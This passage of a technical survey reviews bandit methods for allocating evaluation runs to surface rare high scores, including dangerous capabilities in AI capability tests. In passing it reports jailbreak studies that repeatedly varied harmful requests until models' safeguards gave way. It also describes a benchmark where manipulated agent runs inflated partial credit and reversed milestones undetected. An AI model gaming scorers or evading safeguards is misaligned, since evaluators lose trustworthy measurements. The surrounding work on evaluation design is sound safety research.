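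The last column is Carpentier and Valko's second test, in which the configuration with the heaviest tail usually scores 0. It is more likely than its main rival to beat a given score only if that score is above about 56, which each of them exceeds in roughly one run in 420. The median of batch maxima reaches that score only if batches have at least 290 runs, and the 0.9 quantile only if they have at least 44. QoMax-ETC's batches had about eleven runs. When Baudry and colleagues required at least 100 runs per batch, QoMax-SDA with q = 0.9 gave the right configuration 60% of the runs. ExtremeHunter did better still because its assumption was true here and it estimated the tail from about the highest 5% of scores.

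Giving the best configuration a large share of the runs matters less when tails are light. In the problem with twenty normal distributions, ThresholdAscent gave the best configuration 18% of the runs and QoMax-SDA gave it 76%, but their median best scores were 13 and 14. With five power-law distributions, the median was about 15,600 for ThresholdAscent and 24,500 for QoMax-SDA. An evaluator whose scores have light tails would gain little from using QoMax-SDA instead. All of these tests used at least 1,000 runs.

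Baudry and colleagues estimated regret from quantiles rather than average best scores, because a handful of enormous scores can distort an average. In one test, such scores made ExtremeETC's average over 10,000 searches almost four times ExtremeHunter's, although their medians differed by less than 2%.

### Aiming at a high quantile

A searcher can also target a quantile. *Quantile Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) defines a configuration's q-quantile as the lowest score x such that a run scores x or less with probability at least q. The best configuration is the one with the highest q-quantile.

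Like the median best score, this target is always finite and gives the same ranking on any increasing scale. A searcher can also estimate it without assuming anything about the tail, because each run's score independently has the same chance of exceeding the quantile. In 200 runs, about ten scores should exceed the 95th percentile, and the count will rarely be below four or above sixteen. So the 95th percentile almost certainly lies between the 17th-highest and the 4th-highest score.

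Choosing a quantile amounts to choosing a number of runs. The best of 69 runs has an even chance of exceeding the 99th percentile, so ranking configurations by that percentile is the same as ranking them by their median best of 69 runs. QoMax also compares quantiles, but its target quantile rises as its batches grow, while a quantile bandit's stays fixed. With eleven runs per batch, the median of the batch maxima estimates the 94th percentile of single runs, and their 0.9 quantile estimates the 99th.

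A fixed target quantile misses results rarer than that quantile. If a configuration produces a dangerous result in 0.5% of its runs, its 99th percentile may look harmless, but 1,000 runs would have a 99% chance of producing the result at least once. Raising the target requires more runs. Even for the 99th percentile, it takes 299 runs of one configuration to be 95% sure that at least one score is above it.

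Several methods search for the configuration with the highest quantile. Q-SAR, from *Quantile Bandits for Best Arms Identification* (2020), works with a fixed budget, can look for several top configurations at once, and has a bound on its chance of choosing wrongly. QLUCB, from *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to A/B-testing and best-arm identification* (2019), has no fixed budget. It keeps running the configuration that looks best and its strongest competitor until their confidence intervals no longer overlap. To make this easier, it compares the first at a slightly higher quantile, for example its 96th percentile against the competitor's 95th. *Quantile Multi-Armed Bandits with 1-bit Feedback* (2025) studies the same problem when each run returns only one bit of information.

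These methods aim to identify the best configuration, which can be much harder than finding one high score. David and Shimkin compare the number of runs their approach needs with an earlier bound for quantiles. For a target in the top 1% of scores and a 5% chance of error, the formulas give about 760 runs for their approach and 76,000 for the earlier bound, ignoring constants. The smaller figure requires knowing in advance how likely scores near the ceiling are.

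Hu, Yu and Liao (2019), in *Cascaded Algorithm-Selection and Hyper-Parameter Optimization with Extreme-Region Upper Confidence Bound Bandit*, aim at a high region without estimating a quantile directly. They wanted to choose among machine-learning algorithms, and considered the maximum too unstable a target. Their starting point is Chebyshev's inequality, by which a run has at most a probability θ of scoring

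mean + standard deviation/√θ

or more. They look for the configuration with the highest such level. Means and standard deviations are easier to estimate than maxima, but the formula can greatly exaggerate the importance of spread. With θ = 0.01, one of the values they suggest, it adds ten standard deviations to the mean. The true 99th percentile of a normal score is only 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected best score reaches ten only after more than 10²² runs. The formula would choose Erratic over Steady at any budget, although Steady is the better choice for up to 27 runs.

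ER-UCB itself replaces the standard deviation with the typical distance from a reference score that the searcher picks, and the ranking can depend on that choice. Hu and colleagues tested it on seven configurations with normally distributed scores. The configuration with the best prospects had a mean of 0.84 and a standard deviation of 0.07, while the one with the highest mean had 0.89 and 0.01. With θ = 0.01, the formula ranks the first configuration higher (0.70 to 0.45) if the reference score is 0.85, but ranks the second higher (9.8 to 9.3) if it is 0.

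Hu and colleagues prove that ER-UCB's regret grows only as K ln n, but they measure regret by how many runs exceed a fixed level, so a run that just clears the level counts as much as one that far exceeds it. The bound's constants are also so large that, for those two configurations with a reference score of 0.85, θ = 0.01 and a budget of 1,000 runs, it allows about 6 × 10¹² runs of the wrong configuration.

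## What changes when scores have a ceiling?

A percentage can't go above 100, and no run of AISI's corporate network range can complete more than 32 steps. Such scores don't have the power-law tails that Carpentier and Valko assume. The search depends instead on how high each configuration's ceiling is and how often its runs come close to it. A few runs of each configuration can be enough to find the best one if runs often come close to their ceiling, but the ceiling is little help if they rarely do.

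### Scores that bunch below the ceiling

The most detailed study of bounded scores comes from automated machine learning. Rezaei Balef and colleagues consider someone who has a table of data and wants the model that predicts best. They can choose from several classes of model, such as neural networks and various kinds of decision-tree ensemble, and each class has settings to tune, such as its learning rate. In bandit terms, a class is a configuration, and a run is one tuning step, which tries one group of settings and scores the resulting model.

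They tuned every class separately on four benchmarks and examined the scores.

| Benchmark | Model classes | Datasets | Tuning steps per class | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabRepo | 7 | 200 | 200 | 32 |
| TabRepoRaw | 7 | 30 | 200 | 32 |
| YaHPOGym | 6 | 103 | 200 | 32 |
| Reshuffling | 4 | 10 | 250 | 30 |

Each class had its own ceiling, and most scores were close to it, with a long tail of poor results. Rezaei Balef and colleagues say this happens because, once the tuner has found good settings, many similar ones do almost as well. Configuration B's scores have the opposite shape, with 90 in 5% of its runs and 10 in the rest.

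The class with the highest average score still didn't always produce the highest single score. But because good scores were common, a few runs usually gave a fair estimate of a class's ceiling.

### How MaxUCB chooses the next run

Rezaei Balef and colleagues designed MaxUCB for scores of this kind. It runs every configuration once. Before each later run t, it calculates

best score so far + (c × ln t / nᵢ)²

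for every configuration i, where nᵢ is the number of runs that configuration has had, and runs the one with the highest total. The searcher chooses c, which controls how much the method explores.

For scores between 0 and 1, ordinary UCB instead adds √(2 ln t / nᵢ) to a configuration's average. The table compares the two bonuses at t = 200, with c = 0.5.

| Runs of the configuration | MaxUCB bonus | Ordinary UCB bonus |
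|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.02 | 3.26 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 1.46 |
| 20 | 0.018 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.003 | 0.46 |

Going from 5 runs to 20 halves the ordinary bonus but divides MaxUCB's by 16. A small bonus is reasonable if scores bunch near the ceiling, because the best score then approaches the ceiling faster than the average score converges to its true value. If scores are uniform between 0 and 1, the best of 100 runs is on average 0.01 below the ceiling, while the average of 100 runs has a typical error of about 0.03. At 1,000 runs, the figures are 0.001 and 0.009.

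Suppose two configurations have best scores of 0.8 and 0.7, and more runs don't change either score. After 1,000 runs in total, MaxUCB has given the weaker configuration about 11 runs. If their average scores differ by 0.1 instead, ordinary UCB gives the weaker one about 250.

Giving the weaker configuration so few runs is dangerous if it has a rare high score. If it scores 1.0 in 1% of its runs, 11 runs miss that score 90% of the time, and MaxUCB then uses almost all of the remaining budget on the other configuration.

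The value of c also depends on the scale. Rezaei Balef and colleagues recommend setting c to 0.5 for scores between 0 and 1 and adjusting it to the range for other scores. Because the formula squares c, c should grow with the square root of the range. On a 0-to-100 scale, c = 5 makes the same choices as c = 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale. If c stays at 0.5 on the 0-to-100 scale, the bonus after five runs is only 0.28 points, and the method hardly explores.

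### Measuring how many runs come close

The guarantee for MaxUCB depends on two numbers, L and U, for each configuration. If the configuration's ceiling is b, the chance that a run scores within ε of b must satisfy

L × ε ≤ P(score ≥ b − ε) ≤ U × ε

for every ε up to the full width of the configuration's score range. For a uniform score between 0 and 1, L and U are both 1. If the chance of scoring at least x is 1 − x², scores bunch towards the top, and L = 1 and U = 2. If it is (1 − x)², scores thin out towards the top. U is then 1, but L is 0, because the chance of landing within ε of the ceiling is ε², which eventually falls below any fixed multiple of ε. Rezaei Balef and colleagues give L = 0.1 for this last example, but only because they check no distance smaller than 0.1.

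L has the same role as the constant A in David and Shimkin's Max-CB, but the searcher doesn't have to supply L. MaxUCB's guarantee is useful only if L is large enough.

On the benchmarks, L was mostly above 1 and U mostly below 10. L can't be above 1 for a configuration whose scores cover the whole range from 0 to 1, since every score is within 1 of the ceiling. Values above 1 therefore mean that a class's scores occupied only part of the scale. The estimates also leave out roughly the top and bottom 1% of scores for stability, so a result that occurs in one run in a thousand would not affect the estimated L.

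Let Δ be the gap between the expected best score of the best configuration in n runs and that of an inferior one. The bound on the expected number of runs that MaxUCB wastes on the inferior configuration is

n^(1−x) / (1−x) + 2c × √(U × n) × ln n, where x = 2 × L × c × √Δ.

Here L belongs to the best configuration and U to the inferior one, and x must be below 1. The proof considers two ways the method could make the wrong choice.

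1. The best configuration may have been unlucky so far. After m runs, the chance that its best score plus its bonus is still too low is at most exp(−m × L × (bonus + Δ)). A sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, and the square root of the bonus is c ln t / m. Substituting this makes m cancel, which leaves t^(−x). This cancellation is the reason for squaring the bonus. Adding up these chances over all n runs gives the first term.
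2. The inferior configuration's bonus may still be too large. After m runs, the chance of this is at most m × U × bonus, or U × (c ln t)² / m, which shrinks as m grows. This gives the second term.

### Where the guarantee becomes empty

The bound is useful only if it is smaller than the budget. For n = 1,000, c = 0.5, Δ = 0.25 and U = 1, the table shows how the bound changes as the share of the best configuration's runs that land in the top tenth of a 0-to-1 scale falls. L can be at most that share divided by 0.1, so a share of 0.1% limits L to 0.001/0.1 = 0.01. The table uses the largest L that each share allows.

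| Share of runs in the top tenth | Largest possible L | First term | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 63 | 282 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 237 | 455 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 745 | 964 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 971 | 1,189 |

In the last row, the first term alone allows about 970 wasted runs out of 1,000, and the whole bound is larger than the budget, so the bound would hold even if the method ran the best configuration only once.

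Rare dangerous successes resemble the case in the last row. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten runs on AISI's corporate network range, which is not rare in this sense. With steps rescaled to run from 0 to 1, L would be about 0.7 if every failed run had stopped at step 18. With three successes in 1,000 runs instead, L would be about 0.007. MaxUCB's guarantee is therefore weakest when a capability is just beginning to appear, which is when an evaluator most needs to find it.

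A larger c doesn't solve the problem. Rezaei Balef and colleagues give a formula for the best c when the searcher knows L, the smallest gap and the budget:

c = (1 − 2 ln(ln n) / ln n) / (4 × L × √Δ).

This is about 22 for the last row of the table. The bonus then stays above 0.25, the full gap between the two configurations, until a configuration has had about 300 runs. With four or more configurations, most of the budget would be split almost equally among them.

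With the ideal c, the bound on the extreme regret is of order K × ln n / √n for scores between 0 and 1. Regret on this scale can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative until it falls below 1. Ignoring constants, that takes about 8,000 runs with ten configurations. The bound is loose partly because it uses the share of wasted runs as an upper limit on the regret. In the earlier example, runs were split equally among ten configurations, and the only good one had uniform scores. The limit there is 0.9, but the true regret from 1,000 runs was below 0.01.

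The bound can also be uninformative on the benchmarks. With 200 runs and c = 0.5, the second term alone exceeds the budget if U is above about 7. Rezaei Balef and colleagues call their analysis "not loose" in the main text, but acknowledge in an appendix that the actual number of wasted runs was much lower than the theory allows. The theory did correctly predict that MaxUCB would waste fewer runs on worse classes.

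These limits also weaken their reply to the impossibility theorem, which is that the theorem's counterexamples have absurd values of L, while real tuning scores don't. The simpler example with a single rare score has L = 0.01, which is ordinary for an ability that a model shows only occasionally. The reply works for model tuning because good scores are common there, but an evaluator can't assume that good scores are common before testing.

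### What the benchmarks show

Rezaei Balef and colleagues compared MaxUCB with other bandits and with *combined search*, where one tuner searches all the classes and their settings together. The table shows how many datasets each bandit beat combined search on after 200 steps.

| Method | TabRepo (200 datasets) | TabRepoRaw (30) | YaHPOGym (103) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxUCB | 186 | 24 | 64 |
| Quantile Bayes UCB | 179 | 23 | 65 |
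| Rising Bandits | 185 | 16 | 68 |
| QoMax-SDA | 172 | 9 | 59 |
| Ordinary UCB | 135 | 9 | 62 |
| ER-UCB-S | 135 | 11 | 54 |
| Max-Median | 126 | 6 | 52 |

Only MaxUCB and Quantile Bayes UCB were significantly better than combined search on all three benchmarks. Quantile Bayes UCB is an earlier method by the same group that aims at a high quantile. TabRepo was the easiest test, because combined search tried settings at random there. On the other two, combined search used Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next settings to try.

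MaxUCB also had the best average rank among the bandits. It beat every max k-armed method in the comparison, including ThresholdAscent and both versions of QoMax, though ExtremeHunter wasn't tested. As in Baudry and colleagues' simulations, Max-Median gave the best class either almost all of the runs or almost none.

MaxUCB's lead over Quantile Bayes UCB is small, so the results don't show that aiming at the maximum is much better than aiming at a high quantile. Rising Bandits, which is designed for configurations that improve as they get more runs, won on more YaHPOGym datasets than MaxUCB. On some of those datasets, the best class changes during tuning, which violates MaxUCB's assumption that each configuration's score distribution stays the same.

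The bandits' advantage was greatest early in the search. After 50 steps, MaxUCB was ahead of combined search on 29 of the 30 TabRepoRaw datasets and 102 of the 103 YaHPOGym datasets. Some of this lead probably comes from the set-up, because combined search spent roughly its first 50 steps on an initial sample of settings before learning from the results. The separate tuners had much shorter initial samples.

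Exploration mattered more as the budget grew. With the exploration parameter c set to 0, MaxUCB always runs the configuration with the highest score so far. This setting beat combined search on 19 of the 30 TabRepoRaw datasets after 50 steps, but on only 6 after 200. On YaHPOGym, c = 0.8 won on 75 datasets after 200 steps, compared with 64 for the recommended 0.5.

Rezaei Balef and colleagues also tested MaxUCB on artificial problems, including heavy-tailed ones, and report that it does worse when scores don't fit its assumptions. MaxUCB is a reasonable choice for a graded score on which most runs get close to a configuration's best, but a poor one when nearly all runs fail and the evaluator is looking for a rare success.

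### When every route has the same best score

In classical planning, a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. In *Extreme Value Monte Carlo Tree Search for Classical Planning*, Asai and Wissow (2026) use a bandit to choose which branch of the search to follow at each step. The scores are estimates of the remaining distance to the goal, so lower is better, and no estimate can be below zero.

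The UCB1-Uniform bandit treats the estimates in each branch as uniformly distributed and uses the lowest and highest estimates seen so far as the limits. The table shows how many of 772 planning problems each method solved, on average, when it could evaluate up to 10,000 states per problem.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| UCB1-Uniform | 606 |
| Greedy best-first search, without a bandit | 538 |
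| Ordinary UCB | 412 |
| CHK-Uniform | 375 |
| Robust UCB | 268 |
| MaxSearch | 254 |
| ThresholdAscent | 162 |

Asai and Wissow count the last three as max k-armed methods, although Robust UCB by itself aims at a high total. MaxSearch is Kikkawa and Ohno's method. All three did far worse than the search without a bandit.

A shared best score explains much of this. Every branch that can lead to the goal has the same lowest possible estimate, zero, so predicting a branch's best score doesn't help the program choose between them. The program needs to identify which branch is closer to the goal, and typical estimates are more informative about that. An evaluator has the same difficulty if several configurations can all eventually complete a task, because they all have the same highest possible score.

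The study is weaker evidence for UCB1-Uniform as a general method for bounded scores. UCB1-Uniform isn't a max k-armed method, and its rule is unusual. For a branch with n visits, the index is

midpoint of the estimates − spread × √(6 × n × ln T),

where T is the total number of visits, and the branch with the lowest index comes next. Extra visits therefore make a branch more attractive. If two branches both have estimates between 4 and 6, the method continues with the one it has already visited more often. This helps a planner get through a long stretch in which the estimates don't improve, but in an extreme bandit it could lock the search into one configuration.

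Theoretical guarantees were also poor predictors of the results. CHK-Uniform has the best possible long-run guarantee for the total score when scores are uniform, yet it solved 231 fewer problems than UCB1-Uniform. In a second test, with faster software and a five-minute limit on more recent problems, UCB1-Uniform solved 80.0 problems on average, and its two strongest competitors solved 79.6 and 81.6. UCB1-Uniform scored higher on a measure that rewards speed. That test didn't include the max k-armed methods.

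### How much a better allocation is worth

*When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay?* (Bae, 2026) measures the value of dividing runs well on delivery-style routing problems, where no result can beat a fixed optimum. The solvers are neural networks that propose many tours through a set of cities and keep the shortest. The paper compares giving every problem 100 samples with giving more samples to the problems that benefit most, using the same total sampling budget. The goal is a low sum of shortfalls over many problems, so the task resembles an evaluator's choice of how to divide runs among tasks and is not an extreme bandit.

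On problems like those in the solvers' training data, the best possible division reduced the total shortfall from near-optimal reference tours by only 0.7% to 2.5%. On a mixture of familiar problems and unfamiliar ones with clustered cities, it reduced the shortfall by 13.3% and 11.8% for two solvers, and by 0.5% for the third, which handled clustered cities well. The gain depended on how much the problems differed in difficulty. Average difficulty did not reliably predict the gain, which rose under one way of making problems harder and fell under another.

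These figures assume that the searcher knows in advance how much each problem benefits from more samples. In a more realistic test, Bae took 20 samples of each problem, fitted a curve to predict the benefit of further samples, and updated the curve halfway through the remaining budget. This method achieved 88% and 93% of the best possible gain for the first two solvers, even after counting the initial samples against the budget. For the third solver, the method did slightly worse than an equal split because the curve exaggerated small differences between problems.

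Successive halving, which repeatedly drops the half of the candidates that looks least promising, gained less than this method for all three solvers. It is designed to find a few of the best candidates, but here every problem counted towards the total.

Bae also found that such gains are easy to overestimate. Suppose a researcher estimates the benefit of more samples from a limited number of random reorderings of stored results, then uses the same estimates to choose the best division. The choice tends to favor divisions whose benefit was overestimated by chance. This added 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points to true gains of 1.1% to 1.6%. A short formula removes this error by averaging exactly over every possible group of stored samples.

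A simple improvement to the solver helped much more than a better division of samples. Bae applied 2-opt, a standard procedure that shortens a tour by repeatedly reconnecting pairs of links and takes about three milliseconds per tour. For one solver on the mixed problems, reallocating samples reduced the average shortfall from 28.2% to 24.3%, while an equal split followed by 2-opt reduced it to 2.5%. Reallocating samples and then applying 2-opt gave 2.8%, slightly worse than 2-opt with an equal split.

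The study covers only one kind of routing problem and fairly old solvers, so its percentages may not apply elsewhere. But GPT-4 Turbo's large improvement at exploiting memory errors also came mostly from a better scaffold. An evaluator with ten mediocre configurations may gain more by improving one than by finding a better rule for dividing runs among them.

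## What changes when a run can only pass or fail?

Many capability tests have only two outcomes. The model retrieves the flag or it doesn't, and the run scores 1 or 0. The best of n runs is 1 if any run passes and 0 if they all fail, so a configuration with success probability p has an expected best result of

E[best of n runs] = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Language-model researchers call this quantity pass@k, where k is the number of runs. It rises with p for every n, so the configuration with the highest success probability is best at every budget, and a switch like the one from Steady to Erratic cannot happen. The single-configuration, optimal and greedy oracles therefore all use the configuration with the highest p.

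The mean of a pass/fail score is also p, so the ordinary bandit and the extreme bandit have the same best configuration. But the ordinary player wants as many passes as possible, while the extreme-bandit player gains nothing after the first and so aims to reach it in as few runs as possible.

### Searching before the first success

Suppose one of 20 configurations passes in 2% of its runs and the others never pass. The oracle needs 1/0.02 = 50 runs on average. A searcher who rotates through the configurations runs the good one once every 20 runs. The good configuration fails 49 times on average before it passes, which takes 49 × 20 = 980 runs, and its turn in the final round comes 10.5 runs in on average. The total is about 990 runs, or 19.8 times what the oracle needs, which is close to the factor of K = 20 that no method can beat in the worst case. With a budget of 200 runs, the oracle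 succeeds 98% of the time and the rotation 18% of the time.

A more sophisticated method can't shorten the wait for the first pass, because every score until then is 0. During that wait, MaxUCB cycles through the configurations, since it always picks the one with the fewest runs, and ExtremeHunter has no high scores to count.

Each failure does give a little information, because it makes that configuration less likely to be the good one. If all 20 configurations were equally promising at the start, the best next choice is the one with the fewest failures, which again means rotating through them.

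When several configurations can pass, a formula from Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, shows what each run contributes. If configuration i has success probability pᵢ and gets nᵢ runs, the chance that they all fail is

exp(−(n₁λ₁ + n₂λ₂ + … + n_Kλ_K)), where λᵢ = −ln(1 − pᵢ).

An oracle gives every run to the configuration with the largest λ. When runs are split equally among configurations, adding another helps only if its λ is above the current average, and makes the search worse if its λ is below it. A searcher who has seen only failures can hardly tell which configurations help.

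### Partial credit

A graded score can supply the missing signal. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, scores each task on an average of about 27 checkpoints. Its predecessor used pass/fail scoring, which gives 0 both to an agent that makes no progress and to one that does most of the work but misses a final check. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) uses a published solution to divide each capture-the-flag challenge into checkpoints, such as identifying a service, recovering credentials or opening a first command shell, and counts how many the agent passes.

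Partial credit can save many runs. Suppose the good configuration has to pass four steps in a row and has a 37.6% chance at each, so it still completes the task in 2% of its runs. The other 19 configurations never pass the first step. A searcher who rotates through all 20 now needs about 44 runs on average to see one pass the first step. If the searcher then stays with that configuration, it completes the task after about 91 runs in total, compared with 990 when rotating with only pass or fail results.

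Partial credit helps only when early progress predicts final success, which isn't always true. Suppose configuration D passes the first three steps in every run but lacks a tool that the fourth step requires. Configuration E usually fails at the first step but completes the whole task in 2% of its runs. D averages 3 points and E averages 0.08, so a search guided by partial credit would probably spend its budget on D, which can never complete the task.

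The challenges in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* each have a single solution path, but on a task with several paths, checkpoints taken from one published solution could give little credit to an agent that finds another. *OSWorld 2.0* allows for different paths by checking the final state of the computer instead of a fixed sequence of steps.

Giving permanent credit for every milestone an agent reaches creates a different problem, because the agent may later undo its progress. *PartHackBench* (Yang, Xie and Xiong, 2026) tested this with pairs of runs that had made the same real progress, one honest and one designed to gain extra credit. Such pairs were obtained for 15 of 18 tasks. Scoring by past milestones gave the manipulated runs 0.252 more credit on average than the honest ones and detected none of 14 cases in which the agent had reversed a milestone. A search for the highest partial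 score would tend to select the runs with the most inflated credit.

Checkpoints can also show that an evaluator has misread a failure. In most of its failures on one security task in *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash never reached a state that it was supposed to reuse later. The final results made it seem bad at reusing that state, but they provided little evidence about that ability.

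An evaluator can get around this by starting some runs partway through the task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) analyses one such method, which Phuong and colleagues introduced in 2024. The evaluator divides a task into milestones, prepares a starting state for each, and runs the agent a few times from every state. If an agent has a 10% chance of passing each of four milestones, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing all four in a row. But ten runs from any one prepared state have a 65% chance of producing at least one pass.

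How these figures combine into a chance of finishing the whole task depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. For j milestones with the same small success probability p, and n attempts, the paper approximates the chance of finishing as n × p^j if a failure sends the agent back to the start, and (np)^j / j! if the agent keeps every milestone it has passed. With four milestones at 10% each and 20 attempts, the exact chances are about 0.2% and 13%. An evaluator who assumes failures erase progress would greatly underestimate an agent that can save its work. The estimate can instead be too high if the prepared states are tidier than the ones the agent would reach by itself.

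### Measured output probabilities

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token. If the behaviour in question is one specific output, an evaluator with access to those probabilities can calculate how likely that output is without waiting for it to appear. Suppose one prompt gives the output a probability of 10⁻⁵ and another gives it 10⁻⁸. The output is a thousand times more likely under the first prompt, but a thousand runs of each would almost certainly not produce it.

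A harder problem is estimating how often random inputs produce a rare output. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this problem in small models that always output their most likely token. They compared two approaches. Importance sampling searches for inputs that lead to the rare output and reweights the results to correct for the search. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's logits, the scores that determine its token probabilities, and extends that distribution to rare cases. Both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

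*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The model outputs a target token only if that token has the highest logit. The gap between the target's logit and the highest one therefore provides a graded signal for every input, even if the target never appears.

These studies estimate the probability of a single token. A successful intrusion involves thousands of tokens as well as responses from the target system, and many different sequences can succeed, so the probability of one successful transcript is only a lower bound on p. A prompt that makes that transcript more likely could reduce p if it steers the model away from better routes. Forecasts based on elicitation probabilities don't require choosing a single transcript, but they rely on other assumptions.

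### When success probabilities vary widely

The chance that one configuration fails k times in a row on one task is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially as k grows. Averages over many tasks often fall much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why. They show that the average chance of failure after k tries falls in proportion to k^(−b) if the density of p is close to a power law near zero,

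density of p ≈ C × p^(b−1) for small p.

Conversely, under mild conditions, a power law in the average failure rate implies one in the density of p. The result is stated for the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which nearly equals the average failure rate when failures are rare.

After k tries, the model has probably solved the tasks whose p is well above 1/k, and those left mostly have p below about 1/k. Under the power law above, these low-p tasks make up about (C/b) × k^(−b) of all tasks. An exact calculation of the share still unsolved gives the same power of k with a slightly different constant, C × Γ(b). For example, if p is uniform between 0 and 1, then b = 1 and the expected unsolved share is exactly 1/(k + 1).

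Schaeffer and colleagues checked this against two sets of earlier data. In one, the Pythia family of language models attempted 128 mathematics problems. In the other, researchers repeatedly varied 159 harmful requests to try to get past the safeguards of several leading models. The failure rate fell exponentially on each problem or request, while the average across them mostly followed a power law. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, was an exception. The researchers got past its safeguards on every request within the allowed number of attempts, so no group of nearly impossible requests slowed the fall in its average failure rate.

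Estimating b is difficult because the tasks that matter most may have no successes. If a model fails all 1,000 runs of a task, p could be 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 2 million. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution of p that accounts for how many tasks have a p too low for the sample to measure. On artificial data, their method's relative error in b was about a tenth of that from fitting a line to the average failure rates.

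This power law describes how many tasks have success probabilities near zero. It produces a heavy tail in the *waiting time*, the number of runs before the first pass, whereas ExtremeHunter looks for a heavy tail in the scores, which pass/fail scores can't have. The chance of waiting more than k runs is proportional to k^(−b), so b has the same role as α does for heavy-tailed scores. A long search can find very high results when scores are heavy-tailed, but when waiting times are heavy-tailed, persisting with one task or configuration can use up many runs before the first pass.

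Schaeffer and colleagues measured differences between tasks. The same mathematics applies to different configurations on one task, but their data don't show how widely success probabilities vary between configurations.

### Repeat a failed configuration or replace it?

Suppose an evaluator can draw configurations from a very large pool, and their success probabilities follow a Beta(0.5, 49.5) distribution. The density is proportional to p^(−0.5) × (1 − p)^48.5, so b = 0.5, and the mean is 0.5/50 = 0.01. About a quarter of the configurations pass in fewer than one run in a thousand.

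If the evaluator draws one configuration and keeps running it, the chance that the first k runs all fail is

(49.5/50) × (50.5/51) × (51.5/52) × …, with k factors.

The chance that all 1,000 runs fail is still about 0.22. If the evaluator draws a fresh configuration for every run, each run has an independent 1% chance of passing, so the chance of 1,000 failures is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004.

Both plans average ten passes per 1,000 runs, but using many configurations spreads the passes more evenly between searches. With a single configuration, a search that draws a good one may pass 50 times, although one pass would have been enough, while a search that draws a bad one never passes.

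| Runs of each configuration before replacing it | Configurations used in 1,000 runs | Chance of no pass in 1,000 runs | Average runs until the first pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.004% | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.01% | 109 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.09% | 140 |
| 200 | 5 | 1.7% | 222 |
| Never replaced | 1 | 22% | Infinite |

The last average is infinite because a configuration with success probability p takes 1/p runs on average, and too many configurations have a p close to zero. The median wait is much less extreme, at 148 runs for a single configuration and 69 for a new one each time. Using 20 configurations is enough to get most of the benefit, reducing the chance of total failure from 22% to 0.09%.

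The reason for switching is that each failure lowers the estimate of p. After m failures, the posterior mean (the average p of configurations with that record) is

0.5 / (50 + m).

A new configuration has a 1% chance of passing its next run. After 50 failures the chance is 0.5%, and after 1,000 it is about 0.05%. The chance would also fall under distributions other than the Beta, as long as the pass probability p varies within the pool. A configuration fails m runs in a row with probability (1 − p)^m, so configurations that have only failed tend to have lower values of p. A new draw therefore has a better chance of passing than they do.

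Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, prove the same ordering for graders that make mistakes, if the false-pass and false-failure rates add up to less than 1. They count only real successes that the grader recognises. An evaluator who stops at the first reported pass needs a stricter standard when p is small, because with p = 0.01 and a false-pass rate of 2%, about two in three reported passes are false.

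The argument also requires the new configuration to come from the same pool as the failed one. Suppose an expert has built a configuration whose p has a Beta(1.5, 48.5) distribution, with a mean of 3%. After m failures its posterior mean is 1.5/(50 + m), which reaches 1% at m = 100. The evaluator should therefore run it 100 times before trying random draws from the pool. If configurations resemble each other, as twenty rewordings of one prompt might, each failure also lowers the estimates for the others, and switching helps less.

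The runs must be independent as well. If the model sees its earlier mistakes, later attempts may be better than the first. Meir and colleagues tested this on school mathematics problems by telling the model that its last answer was wrong and asking again. With an average of two attempts per problem, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model solved 78.9% of the problems this way, compared with 49.6% when it repeated each problem independently until it was solved. It solved 97.0% when it moved to another problem after every failure.

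### More configurations than runs

An evaluator can write far more prompts than any budget would let them test. Bandit researchers call this problem the infinitely many-armed bandit. The player draws arms from a *reservoir*, a distribution of possible arms, and must decide whether to pull a known arm again or draw a new one.

Most of the research is about finding an arm with a high mean. In *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits* (2015), the player names one arm at the end, and Carpentier and Valko measure how far its mean falls short of the highest possible mean. The number of arms to try depends on the shape of the reservoir near its top. *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) explains that the player needs to try fewer arms if good ones are common there. For example, if a tenth of all arms are close enough to the best, ten draws will include one on average, but it takes a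 hundred draws if only a hundredth are.

When the player knows little about the reservoir, a more modest goal is to find an arm in its top few percent, as in *Pure Exploration in Infinitely-Armed Bandit Models with Fixed-Confidence* (2018). Nishihara and colleagues mention a "rule of 59", which is that the best of 59 random draws is in the top 5% with probability at least 95%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The rule applies to any reservoir, but it only makes it likely that a good configuration is among the 59. With pass/fail scores, the evaluator still has to find out which one it is.

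*On the Detection of Mixture Distributions* (2016) describes the "most biased coin" problem, in which a player has an infinite bag of heavy and light coins and wants to find a heavy one. Heavy coins land heads more often, and the player must choose between flipping the same coin again and taking a new one. *Finding a most biased coin with fewest flips* (Chandrasekaran and Karp, 2012) gives a strategy that minimises the expected number of flips for a required level of confidence.

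Suppose 10% of coins are heavy and land heads 2% of the time, while light coins land heads 1% of the time. A player who takes a new coin for every flip sees the first head after about 91 flips on average. To be 95% sure a particular coin is heavy, the player needs roughly 1,300 flips of that coin, plus the flips spent on light coins. An evaluator who needs only one success should therefore avoid methods designed to identify the best configuration. If light coins never land heads, finding a head and finding a heavy coin take the same number of flips, because a single head proves the coin is heavy.

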